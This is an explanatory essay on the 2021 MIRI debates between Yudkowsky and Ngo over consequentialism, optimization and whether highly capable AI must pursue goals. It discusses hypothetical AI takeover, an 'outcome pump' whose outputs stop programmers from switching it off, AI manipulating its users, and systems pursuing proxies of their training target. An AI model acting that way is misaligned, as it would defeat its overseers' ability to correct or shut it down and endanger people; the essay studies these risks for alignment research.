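# What the participants in the 2021 MIRI conversations disagreed about: consequentialism and optimization

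## The participants, the format and the words each side brought

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of written debates about how hard it will be to make powerful artificial intelligence safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, hosted them on the chat platform Discord from September to November 2021 and published the logs between November 2021 and March 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the central participant, argued that alignment, getting an AI to do what its makers intend, is extremely hard. He also argued that the world was nowhere near ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. The researchers who debated him were mostly more optimistic, though they disagreed with him on different points.

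Much of the disagreement involved the word "consequentialism". In philosophy it names a moral theory, but Yudkowsky meant something else by it. Richard Ngo, his main opponent in the first weeks, had used it in a narrower sense in an account of AI agency published a year earlier. Their disagreement may therefore have come from different expectations of future AI systems, different uses of the word, or both.

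### Who talked, and when

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, held the pessimistic side. The index of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists the main guests with their employers: Ngo of OpenAI (he had moved there from DeepMind), Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Beth Barnes, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and MIRI's Rob Bensinger joined at various points. MIRI gives these dates:

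| Date (2021) | Main speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5–12 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Difficulty of alignment |
| 14 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Gains in AI capability; the value of "consequentialism" for prediction |
| 14–15 September | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Takeoff speed |
| 18–20 September | Soares, Tallinn, Yudkowsky | How an AGI would think |
| 20–21 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | AI progress |
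| 21–22 September | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Trends and economic effects |
| 22–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Concrete predictions |
| 23 September–2 October | Open to all | Technology forecasting |
| 25 September | Ngo, with comments | Ngo's own case |
| 4 October | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Scientific reasoning and pivotal acts |
| 19 October–27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; human intelligence |
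| 6–14 November | Shah, Yudkowsky | Why alignment generalizes less readily than capability |

Most of the argument about consequentialism is in the Ngo sessions. The Christiano sessions are mainly about takeoff speed, how fast AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. MIRI also included two essays on forecasting in the series, one by Yudkowsky and a reply by Karnofsky.

### Moderation, summaries and publication

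The opening transcript, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, shows the format. The two men typed for about ninety minutes, broke for a meal and typed again. Soares moderated lightly. On 5 September he kept the time, asked for some back-and-forth on Ngo's restatement of Yudkowsky's view, and after the break proposed a crux, a point that would change someone's mind if it came out differently. It concerned pivotal acts, actions that would stop anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. Soares asked whether a system able to perform one would by default be using its outputs to optimize the future, unless its makers did serious technical work to prevent it. Nobody asked what "optimize the future" covered, and Ngo accepted the question as a crux for one such act, doing better alignment research, and perhaps for some others, though not necessarily for most.

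By the end of that session, Soares was joking that the other two were doing all his jobs for him. In notes on the 14 September session in Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, one reader praises his framing of the issues but complains that the debaters spent too long on principles of reasoning, and wishes he had been more heavy-handed in keeping them to the subject.

Between sessions the participants wrote summaries and commented on one another's wording. On 8 September Ngo posted a document summarizing both positions, in which he wrote that Yudkowsky believed alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that "will" turned a claim about present courses of action into an unconditional prophecy. Ngo revised the line, Yudkowsky objected again, and on 10 September they settled on adding "on our current trajectory". The document contains no comparable exchange over "agency"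 or "goal-oriented". On 25 September Ngo posted a second write-up, of his own beliefs, and the others again commented in the margins.

In a preface added on 6 November, Yudkowsky asked readers to report his statements as replies to a particular person, not as his main idea, because people have different sticking points and he changes what he tells them accordingly. He also acknowledged that he had come to the early sessions with things he wanted to get across, while Ngo had come with questions, so some of his answers look evasive on the page. Given both remarks, a phrase he offered to one listener may be a fresh attempt at explanation rather than a definition.

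Bensinger lightly edited *2021 MIRI Conversations* and posted it on the forum LessWrong. He and his colleagues fixed typos, broke up paragraphs and moved some messages to make the exchanges easier to follow. They left out only the names of people who preferred not to appear. The first transcript was public by mid-November 2021, while some of the conversations were still going on. The last one, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), includes a message of 25 November in which Bensinger shared extracts from the public discussion in the chat, so from about then on the debaters knew how readers were responding. Shah summarized the Ngo debate for the chat, then revised the summary for the Alignment Newsletter (2022), which circulated it in January. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) dates the final posts to 28 February. A public question session, *AI views and disagreements AMA*,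 followed on 2 March, with the researchers answering in a personal capacity.

### What Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Yudkowsky uses the word with no moral content, to mean that an output was selected because of what it leads to. A burglar who picks a window because it leads to the safe is a consequentialist in this sense, and a competent one if he empties the safe.

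He was using it this way by November 2007, when his blog post *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* compared three ways an animal can come to do what helps it leave offspring. The slowest is natural selection. A squirrel that eats nuts in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates and has young, so the genes behind nut-eating spread over many generations without any brain having to understand why. Reinforcement learning is faster. Evolution gives the animal a reward signal, such as a sensor for calories, and the animal repeats whatever triggered the signal. It can learn as soon as the reward arrives, rather than over generations. The fastest way is for a brain to predict the consequences of an act beforehand.

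His example of the last was a 1970 experiment with chimpanzees. The experimenter locks food in a transparent box, puts the key to that box in a second transparent box, and so on through five boxes. A second series of five boxes leads to no food. The chimpanzee chooses between two keys, one for each series, and to choose well it has to work back from the food to the key in front of it. Chimpanzees can learn to do this. Yudkowsky called it "consequentialist reasoning, backward chaining from goal to action".

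Yet the title of the post attributes consequentialism to DNA, which does no backward chaining. The follow-up, *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), says that natural selection reasons consequentially in a sense, "but only by depending on the actual consequences". So the word already had a narrow use, for a mind that imagines results and chooses an act accordingly, and a wide use, for anything that keeps or discards things according to their results, with or without a mind. *Thou Art Godshatter* also shows that what a process selects for can differ from what its products want, which the wide use tends to hide. Selection for reproductive success alone produced people who want sugar, music and sex with birth control.

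By 2021 the wide use of the term had become the usual one. Yudkowsky told Ngo on 8 September that two examples, human intelligence and biological evolution, had not been enough for him to see the general notion. He said he understood it only after a third, an unpublished time travel story of his in which the universe permits only consistent histories. Events in the story had to happen in one very particular way for the time loop to close, and they did, including the deaths of the people who built the time machine, although nobody had planned this. In 2021 MIRI glossed his term as a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". In notes from the same week as the conversation with Ngo, Soares took up the question of whether the property belongs to a plan or to whatever does the planning.

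Readers who came to the transcripts without this history had little to help them, though MIRI's background reading included *Rationality: A–Z*, the collected edition of Yudkowsky's blog posts, which contains *Thou Art Godshatter*. The word "consequentialism" came up only near the end of the first session, after Ngo had suggested that something like deontology, acting by rules or duties, is a natural way for minds to work. That context was especially likely to mislead readers, since deontology is the standard rival of consequentialism in ethics. Earlier in the day Yudkowsky had deliberately avoided his usual terms, because he thought they confused people, and had spoken instead of searching for an input whose predicted result gets a high score.

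### Optimization in bits

"Optimization" has a more exact pedigree. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on it. Take all the outcomes that could have occurred and rank them by some order of preference. Look at the outcome that did occur, and count how many are at least as good. Then:

optimization in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes)

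Suppose a librarian wants five books in alphabetical order and ranks the 120 possible orders by how many pairs of books are the wrong way round. An order's score in bits depends on the fraction of orders that are at least as good, and each halving of that fraction adds one bit. Perfect order is one outcome in 120, which scores about 6.9 bits. If one neighbouring pair is swapped, five orders are at least as good (the perfect one and the four with a single swap), so the fraction is 1 in 24 and the score is about 4.6 bits. An order from the middle of the ranking scores less than one bit.

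The formula has no term for a mind, a plan or how anybody found the outcome. Readers noticed this at once, and one commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks. The first is to write ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code would do it. The second is to write ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, yet the task is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already seen the short solution, and that it would be harder than the second for a searcher guessing blindly. He wanted to distinguish raw optimization from both impressiveness and intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

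Another comment poses a harder problem for anyone who hopes to judge danger from the number. In its example, an AI has only one goal, that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin and then takes over a star's entire energy output to make sure. The measure assigns this about one bit of optimization, since half the possible outcomes would have met the goal anyway. The reply to the song example does not address this case. Bits of optimization depend on the ranking and on the list of possible outcomes, and an AI can do enormous damage in pursuit of an easy goal. Yudkowsky conceded in the post that nobody can calculate the number for the great majority of real problems, and offered it as an ideal to measure other methods against. He defines optimization as any process that pushes outcomes into a small set ranked high by some ordering.

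### Ngo's six traits

In his 2020 report *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo devoted a chapter to goals and agency and divided agency into six abilities: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. A self-aware agent understands that it is part of the world and affects it. Planning means considering many possible courses of action, including long ones. Consequentialism means choosing among those plans by the value of their outcomes. Scale is sensitivity to effects that are large or far off, coherence is the whole system working to carry out the chosen plan, and flexibility is the ability to change the plan when circumstances change.

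Each of these abilities comes in degrees. Ngo considered people only partly consequentialist, because they often keep to rules whatever the outcome. A system can also have some of the abilities without the others. Answering a reader of the chapter, Ngo imagined wanting to put a cup on a table and finding that this somehow required world peace. He would give up on the cup, because although he chose his actions for their results, his goal was limited to an ordinary kitchen. He saw no reason why an AI could not treat all its goals this way, and he expected AI systems to develop agency only to the extent that training selected for it.

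A chimpanzee with two keys is a consequentialist under both Ngo's definition and the one in Yudkowsky's 2007 posts. Natural selection is a consequentialist only under Yudkowsky's, because Ngo's requires considering plans and natural selection considers none. This difference affected the conversations. When Yudkowsky insisted that a task requires consequentialism, a reader of Ngo's chapter would take him to mean that it requires one ability out of six, and would ask whether engineers could leave out the other five. Yudkowsky thought of consequentialism as whatever gets the work done, so the question seemed to him like a request to get the work done without the thing that does it.

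Ngo preferred the word "agentic" in the debates. He admitted on 5 September that it was "quite underspecified", and three days later he defined agency as roughly "large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long timeframes". That definition includes the scale and persistence from his list but drops consequentialism as a separate item. In the chat he also distinguished agents that directly try to achieve goals in their actual situation from systems that only write good plans for somebody else. A consequentialist, in the sense Ngo had in mind there, uses its problem-solving skills to choose its own actions.

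### Expected utility

*AGI safety from first principles* also contains Ngo's objection to describing agents by their expected utility. An agent choosing between actions with uncertain results can give each possible outcome a number for how good it is, called its utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability under that action and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, used the example of a sick sister and a dose of penicillin. If her survival is worth 1 and her death 0, and the drug raises her chance of living from 0.3 to 0.9, then giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3.

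"Utility" invites the same misunderstanding as "consequentialism". The rule of maximizing expected utility is not specific to utilitarianism, and the essay *Expected Utility Maximization* points out that it works equally well with values no utilitarian would accept. Ngo had a different objection, that practically any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the theorist can choose the function afterwards, so people learn little about a system from hearing it called a utility maximizer. The opposing argument is that AGIs will behave as if they were maximizing expected utility. Bales traces this argument partly to Yudkowsky in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, and on 14 September Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether it predicts anything.

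### A test for verbal disputes

In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers published a method for telling whether a disagreement is about words or about the world. The classic example of a disagreement about words comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel clings to the trunk and keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being first north of the squirrel, then east, then south, then west, but not if it means being first in front of it, then at its side, then behind it, because the squirrel's belly faces him all the way. The people arguing agree on where the man and the squirrel are at every moment, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

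In Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes*, a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. To test for this, the parties stop using the expression and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was about more than the word. If the new sentence contains another word they may understand differently, they stop using that one too. For example, two philosophers who stop saying "free will" may still disagree about whether moral responsibility is possible in a deterministic world, and may then have to stop saying "moral responsibility".

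Chalmers adds that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is arguing. The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive one between another pair who also disagree about the underlying facts. Yudkowsky debated half a dozen people in much the same vocabulary, so deciding whether his dispute with Ngo was verbal does not settle the question for his dispute with Christiano.

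If Yudkowsky called natural selection a consequentialist and Ngo denied it, they would disagree only about the word, because both accept that genes spread according to their actual effects on reproduction and that no one imagined those effects in advance. But they could also disagree about whether an AI trained only to prove theorems, and far better at it than any human, would need only a small change to start manipulating people. They could state that disagreement without using the word "consequentialist", and evidence could bear on it.

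Yudkowsky gave a reason for caution with the test. He told Ngo that people who understand one statement of the idea then invent a slightly different version of the same thing and say that this one isn't consequentialism. He thought they needed practice on examples, much as a child may need to work with apples and then money before grasping that the order of adding makes no difference. If he was right, two people can agree with the same plain sentence and still understand it differently. It is safer to compare how they apply the sentence to particular cases and what they expect to happen.

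## 5 September 2021: can a system be highly intelligent without pursuing goals?

Ngo began by agreeing that people would find it very hard to align an AI of unlimited ability. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky because he doubted that people would have to do it alone. He said that at a certain point AIs would be doing most of the alignment work. Much of the session was about whether an AI able to do that work would already be dangerous.

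In Yudkowsky's best case, only a few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years, and one of them would have to use it for a pivotal act before the technology spread. His stock example was an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines and melts every GPU, the kind of chip that AI systems run on. He used the example only to convey how powerful the act would have to be, and did not plan to carry it out. Ngo proposed a different act, which was to have an AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

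Ngo saw alignment research as solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call the task. Ngo then said, more carefully, that people might build AIs that understand the world significantly better than humans do but are significantly less agentic.

### Why Ngo expected understanding without ambition

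Ngo thought human history explained why people both understand the world and try to change it. Our ancestors spent their days surviving, and evolution shaped them to compete for power within a tribe far more than to do science. He thought people want to take over the world mainly because it is so similar to taking over a tribe. He expected a network that learns by predicting text or answering questions to lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals, because it has no such past.

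Ngo added that genes pass on very little of what parents have learned, so each child has to learn about the world again. He called this the genomic bottleneck and argued that without it, individual humans would be much worse at unfamiliar tasks. Neural networks do not face this bottleneck. Yudkowsky accepted this point and the one about survival without argument. A reader of the transcript objected that most of the genome is junk, so space in it cannot be scarce. Ngo replied that he also meant the difficulty of getting knowledge from parents' brains into genes, and from genes into children's brains.

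His evidence from AI was GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, which could do a range of reasoning tasks while hardly pursuing any goals. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if researchers had first had to train such models to act in complex simulated environments.

### Deep patterns and red cars

Yudkowsky began his reply by describing all the tasks as searches for an input that leads to a high-scoring result. A bridge designer looks for a design that will carry a load, and a con man looks for words that will make someone hand over money. In both cases, most possible inputs fail, and something has to find one that works.

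Yudkowsky then argued that ways of finding good inputs carry over from one task to another. Humans prove theorems with the reasoning their ancestors used to make flint handaxes and deal with each other. They also design cars, though they have no brain region specialized for it as the visual cortex is for vision. He had made this point years earlier to the economist Robin Hanson, who, by Yudkowsky's account, expected AI to need separate training for many domains. Yudkowsky called structure that carries over in this way "deep", and contrasted it with a large stock of memorized "shallow" patterns.

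In the last step, which concerned training, Yudkowsky compared an AI trained to do research to a system trained to drive red cars and never shown a blue one. The system would be able to drive blue cars too, because the skill has almost nothing to do with the paint. Its engineers might manage to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but leaving them out of the training would not make it incapable. Taking over the world is the blue car in this comparison. Yudkowsky claimed that the ability to take over would be readily available if anything inside the system ever directed it toward doing so. He did not claim that an AI doing research must at some point also be seizing power.

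The driving comparison is a clear illustration, but as an argument it assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Colour is plainly irrelevant to driving, whereas Ngo and Yudkowsky were debating how much research and conquest have in common. The comparison is also about ability, and Ngo's claim was partly about motive. He could accept that a brilliant scientific AI would quickly learn how to conquer and still doubt that it would try to.

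Yudkowsky also made an argument that did not depend on the details. He said that someone who does not know what proving theorems requires will predictably underestimate how much mental abilities overlap. Ngo replied that people who do not know how different abilities work also tend to make the opposite mistake and lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

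After that exchange, the charge of bias could not resolve much of the disagreement, which depended on what the tasks have in common. Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining that to anyone. He was also working with Cotra on trying to explain it, so he was reluctant to go over it in the chat.

GPT-3 fitted awkwardly into Yudkowsky's account. He counted it as evidence against Hanson, because a simple design had generalized even more widely than Yudkowsky had argued it should. But when Ngo cited it as an example of reasoning without agency, Yudkowsky described it as memorized shallow patterns and suspected that enlarging it would not be enough to produce AGI. He also noted that it has no equivalent of the setting that makes MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, search further ahead. Both readings can be right if GPT-3 lies somewhere between them, but together they make it hard to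 tell what a language model would have had to do to count as evidence against him.

Ngo doubted that the boundary was sharp. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview published after the debates, Filan (2022) asked him whether AGI needs real reasoning as opposed to pattern recognition. Ngo thought it did, but he saw no fundamental difference between the two and leaned towards the view that explicit reasoning is one kind of pattern matching. He said a system can rely on memorized rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but needs more than memorization when tasks are long, environments are varied or data is scarce. This is nearly the contrast Yudkowsky drew, except that Ngo treated it as a difference of degree rather than of kind.

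### The theorem prover

Ngo and Yudkowsky's clearest test case was mathematics. Ngo imagined an AI that learns by proving theorems, perhaps with a second system setting the problems. He expected it could become far better than any human at mathematics without having goals about the outside world, and he asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled this out.

Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory that he described as only mildly beyond human reach. He said this would offer a plausible, though not certain, way to save the world. Engineers could try to build a shallow mind that memorizes a vast number of proof patterns through self-play and searches very far, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

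Ngo interjected that he was thinking of a mind that understands mathematics *more* deeply than humans do but perhaps understands nothing else. Both men accepted that a superhuman, non-agentic prover was plausible, but Yudkowsky had accepted this only for a shallow prover, and his account of why it might be safe did not fit the one Ngo described.

They also disagreed about what mathematicians do. Ngo compared mathematics to pattern recognition and contrasted it with being a chief executive, which takes long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods. Yudkowsky answered that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He said that even a prover with insides like GPT-3's would need an outer program to direct its search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go. He thought that outer program might be powerful enough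 without being able to reflect on itself. Such a prover chooses steps because of where they lead, so it is a consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense, but he was willing to call it "not agentic". Evidently he thought a consequentialist's danger depended on how general its search was and whether that search extended to the real world.

He objected that proofs would not save anyone. If somebody named a pivotal act made up entirely of machine-checkable theorems, he would switch to working on it at once, but he knew of none. AI has since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians, which bears on the first half of his position but not on his objection that proofs would not save anyone.

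Ngo had picked theorem proving as a clean example of solving scientific problems, and alignment as a particularly hard example. Yudkowsky thought theorem proving left out nearly everything that makes science dangerous. A computer can check a formal proof, whereas people have to understand and judge a proposed solution to alignment. Scientists form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model that world. Many kinds of science also require experiments, and designing one means searching for a set-up whose consequences would distinguish between hypotheses.

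Ngo replied that modelling the world comes in degrees. He said some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider is very different from what an agent with a body sees and hears. He thought an AI could do science with very little self-awareness, because training is unlikely to produce a self-model without strong pressure towards one. Yudkowsky answered that an AI might not need a self-model to do science, but training might still produce something very close to one, especially if it helped even slightly. He granted that an AI working only on data it hadn't helped produce would be more dangerous than a prover and maybe less dangerous than an active experimenter, but again he could think of no pivotal act that needed only such an AI.

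Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to stating their difference plainly when Ngo said that causal impact also comes in degrees, and that a scientist needs far less of it than a chief executive. Yudkowsky thought the amount of impact mattered less than the facilities required to have any. He compared this to making mRNA vaccines in the sixteenth century, when making one would not be much easier than making a hundred million. Ngo agreed about the facilities, but still thought that a system can be slightly able to reason about affecting the world, and that the training data might determine how able it is. He added that he did not expect Yudkowsky to agree.

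### The village idiot and Einstein

Before the meal break, Ngo had asked how far above human level a system trained only to answer questions and understand the world could get before it decided to take over. Yudkowsky thought an AGI at the level of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He usually treats the gap between the two as tiny on the scale of possible minds, but here he thought it made a structural difference.

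Ngo argued that because evolution had done very little to adapt brains to science, an AI as good as Einstein at science would be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought Ngo would overestimate how much easier it was as long as he did not know what the two skills have in common. Neither offered a measure of the difference in difficulty.

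### An agent that forgets what it is doing

Later in the session, Ngo described a system that might fall within that distance. It was trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days, and it is very good at finding patterns in the data. If it runs for a week or a month, it forgets what it was doing and loses coherence, much as GPT-3 does in a long text. Ngo said this happens because long-term memory is a specific skill, and nobody had trained the system in it.

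Yudkowsky considered it one of the obvious precautions to limit how far back a system can look and raise the limit only as far as a task required. He did not think such precautions were enough to make a system safe, partly because information about earlier events can leak past the limit through the system's internal state. Ngo thought training could impose the limit automatically if the agent gained nothing from a long attention span.

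Yudkowsky countered with a result he remembered from a language model called Transformer-XL. Its attention window, the earlier text it can use to make a prediction, had grown from about 380 tokens (words or pieces of text) in training to about 4,000 afterwards. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase. Yudkowsky said that after seeing a tenfold increase, he would not be surprised by a hundredfold one either. Ngo would have been a little surprised by that, but assumed it would happen eventually.

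The real increases were smaller. In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) lengthened the window by a factor of between four and five, from 384 in training to 1,600 in evaluation on one set of Wikipedia text, and from 784 to 3,800 on another, where the model predicted characters. Yudkowsky, who had said "something like that" about his numbers, seems to have combined the shorter training length with the longer evaluation length.

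The result is also weaker evidence against Ngo than either man took it to be. Dai and colleagues had designed a new way of encoding word positions to allow a longer window, and in their comparison a longer window helped only with this encoding. The gain was also modest. In one test, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 23.43 to 23.09. Besides, looking back over more text is a different skill from keeping to a plan for a month.

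Ngo's own expectations were a bigger problem for his example. If coherence extends tenfold as easily as he allowed, an agent trained on one-day experiments might stay coherent for ten days, which is past the point where he imagined it failing. He had also predicted in his 2020 report that researchers would aim for longer time horizons, because important jobs need them. In the interview with Filan, he said that going from a week to a couple of months should be about as hard as going from a day to a week. On that view, the forgetful agent is a stage on the way to a more persistent one. It could help with alignment only if people used it before their competitors moved on to more persistent agents.

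### Rules, obedience and paperclips

With half an hour left, Ngo tried another approach and suggested that something like deontology is a fairly natural way for minds to operate. Yudkowsky replied that if this were true, bureaucracies and books of regulations would work much better than they do.

He argued that even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour to achieve, because reality is complicated. A courier can see that a road is closed and go another way. A rulebook that produced the same deliveries would need a rule for the closed road, another for the flooded detour, and so on for everything else that could happen. People write regulations because they do not trust one another to pursue a goal honestly, but a rulebook would have to be impossibly long to match an agent that observes the world and plans for itself.

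Ngo agreed with all of this and said he had put his claim far too generally. He meant that a mind could have "obedience" as its rough goal just as plausibly as making paperclips, the standard example of an arbitrary aim for an AI. He did not mean that rules could replace planning, and an obedient agent can plan as cleverly as the courier. The misunderstanding over "deontology" was a verbal dispute in Chalmers's sense, and they cleared it up in about ten minutes.

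They did disagree about obedience. Ngo expected that plenty of training data rewarding obedience would make it about as strong in an AI as the survival instinct is in people, which he considered a pretty good start. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximize genetic fitness, which people don't have even though evolution selected only for fitness. Ngo replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't desire it. Yudkowsky still expected hard optimization to produce things that merely correlate with the target in training. Ngo gave the usual example of an AI that does whatever a person will rate highly rather than what the person wants.

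Yudkowsky also thought that an AI would learn to want paperclips much more easily than it would learn to obey, even if engineers could install simple goals exactly, and he said the reasons were structural. His first attempt to give such a reason was the book of regulations, but it isn't relevant to obedience as a goal. It was 11:30 p.m. for Ngo by then, and they stopped. They planned to resume there, but three days later Ngo suggested starting elsewhere, and they discussed planners instead.

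In a comment added after the session, Tallinn said he saw rules as a matter of trust, since an agent that follows them is easier to reason about, and people will accept some loss of competence in return. That is a reason to want rule-following AIs, but it isn't evidence about whether training would produce them.

Ngo later accepted a reason of the kind Yudkowsky had not yet given. He told Filan that by "aligned" he roughly meant "obedient", describing a system that follows the intention of an instruction and then waits for the next one. Such a system has to break a task into smaller goals and pursue them, but unlike a paperclip maximizer, it must never make persuading or manipulating its users one of those goals. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was right that this exception becomes less natural as the system's ability grows.

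### What remains without the contested words

Ngo used "agentic" to mean several things within a few hours. At first he called a system less agentic if it lacked the machinery for pursuing goals. But when he said that the genomic bottleneck had made humans more agentic, he meant that it had made them better at unfamiliar tasks. A system can have some of that skill without pursuing goals. GPT-3, for example, could attempt many tasks it had not been specifically trained for, but it had no particular goals. Yudkowsky then took "not agentic" to mean lacking deep problem-solving patterns. On that reading Ngo's proposal sounds almost contradictory, because Yudkowsky thought general intelligence consisted of those patterns.

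When Yudkowsky asked what Ngo meant by "shallow", they roughly agreed that a system's understanding is shallow if it fails on examples mildly outside its training data. Yudkowsky wanted to illustrate this with a future model that could multiply 27 by 18 but could not find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, but conceded that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had already shown these two problems to be close together. Neither said how to tell in advance what counts as mildly outside.

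Their main disagreement can be stated without either word. Ngo expected a range of ability above the human level in which AIs could do valuable research, including alignment research, without trying to take power. Yudkowsky expected that any AI able to change humanity's prospects would already be beyond that range, unless its makers had done a great deal of work to prevent it. Ngo told Filan that he agreed with Yudkowsky about the limiting case of very high intelligence, but doubted that the same reasoning held for systems slightly or even significantly better than humans. He hoped that AIs would overtake people at mathematics and alignment research before they overtook them at seeking power.

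That range has to be wider for some jobs than for others. Yudkowsky kept asking which job Ngo had in mind, and remarked that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Ngo ended the session by saying that he should think more about which pivotal acts he would defend. Six months later he still favoured using AIs for alignment research, along with action by governments, but he could not name a specific proposal that he thought would work.

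## 8 to 12 September 2021: is consequentialism in the plan or in the planner?

When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on 8 September, Ngo asked to start from Yudkowsky's description of problem-solving as a search for inputs whose results score highly. Yudkowsky doubted that he could teach the idea by talking about it. He recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's story about students who had learned that "a medium with an index" polarizes the light it reflects but did not realize that this applied to sunlight coming off water. He thought people had the same trouble with consequentialism.

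Ngo offered to stop arguing for a while and try to learn, and asked what in humans came closest to real consequentialism. Yudkowsky replied that humans contain only fragments of it. If a person can find food in two very different environments, he argued, something inside them must be finding movements that end in food. He claimed that people succeed at things only insofar as these fragments, working together, resemble the full structure. Ngo spent much of the session trying to find out where in a system Yudkowsky thought that structure was.

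### The cat and the visual cortex

Ngo's first example was the visual cortex. He found what it does impressive, but would call it pattern recognition rather than a search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, and said there was a reason no animal consists entirely of visual cortex. A cat also has to find movements that end with a caught mouse. Ngo suggested that the motor cortex might work like the visual cortex in reverse, turning a general command such as "grab that cup" into the firing of particular nerve cells. If so, most of the cat's consequentialism would be in the parts of the brain between the visual cortex and the motor cortex.

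Yudkowsky disagreed, partly about where in the cat the consequentialism was. He preferred to call the whole cat "a baby consequentialist", because it keeps catching mice when its surroundings change. He accepted that the rest of the cat had more consequentialism than its visual cortex, but warned that anyone who inspected the neurons one at a time might not find it in any of them.

He explained that when a cat fails to catch a mouse, its brain makes small adjustments in many places. The next time, the cat uses the adjusted patterns without any obvious search. The patterns all favour catching the mouse because past successes and failures shaped them, through machinery that evolution built. If missing a mouse does not change the visual cortex, the visual cortex is not part of this loop.

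Ngo took this to mean that animals have three levels of consequentialism: evolution, reinforcement learning and planning. Yudkowsky would not call them levels. He said evolution produced reinforcement learning and planning as local rules that had helped animals reproduce. He thought humans have spaceships partly because they do more explicit searching than cats do.

Ngo had asked about a place in the brain, and Yudkowsky had answered largely with the brain's history. The difference matters because an engineer can hope to leave consequentialism out if it sits in one component, but there may be nothing to remove if it is spread through thousands of small adjustments that training made because they worked.

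### A poem and a time machine

Ngo then asked what counted as search, which he thought of as considering many possibilities. When he writes a poem line by line, he may look only a few words ahead and consider a couple of possibilities at a time, yet the finished poem can be highly optimized. He mentioned a distinction that Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, had drawn between selection and control. A selection process can try many candidates and keep the best, like a program that tests thousands of wing designs. A control process can't test candidates first and has to steer as it goes, like a thermostat. Ngo asked whether control counted as search too, and gave the example of a footballer dribbling a ball down the field.

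Yudkowsky had already said that planning is only one way to succeed at search, and that a strong enough search is dangerous whatever the details. Instead of answering yes or no, he now described a mindless paperclip maximizer, an example he had been giving people for years. It is a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. Ngo recognized it as the Outcome Pump from Yudkowsky's earlier writing.

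An outcome pump doesn't consider options or make predictions. Suppose its programmers would switch it off if they could, which would mean fewer paperclips. Outputs that stop the programmers then lead to more paperclips, so the pump emits one of them. It doesn't need a desire to survive or a dislike of people to do this. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger is "in the territory itself", meaning it comes from facts about which actions produce paperclips, not from the psychology of whatever finds those actions.

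He granted that the pump is far more powerful than any AI. It can in effect buy the winning ticket in a truly random lottery, whereas a superintelligence would have to rig the draw. He used the pump to set a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do. If a human can see a way to make a certain number of paperclips, a superintelligence will make at least that many, because it will not miss a strategy the human can see. He had hoped this would stop people from assuming that an AI would conveniently overlook things, as characters in stories do, but he said it had not worked.

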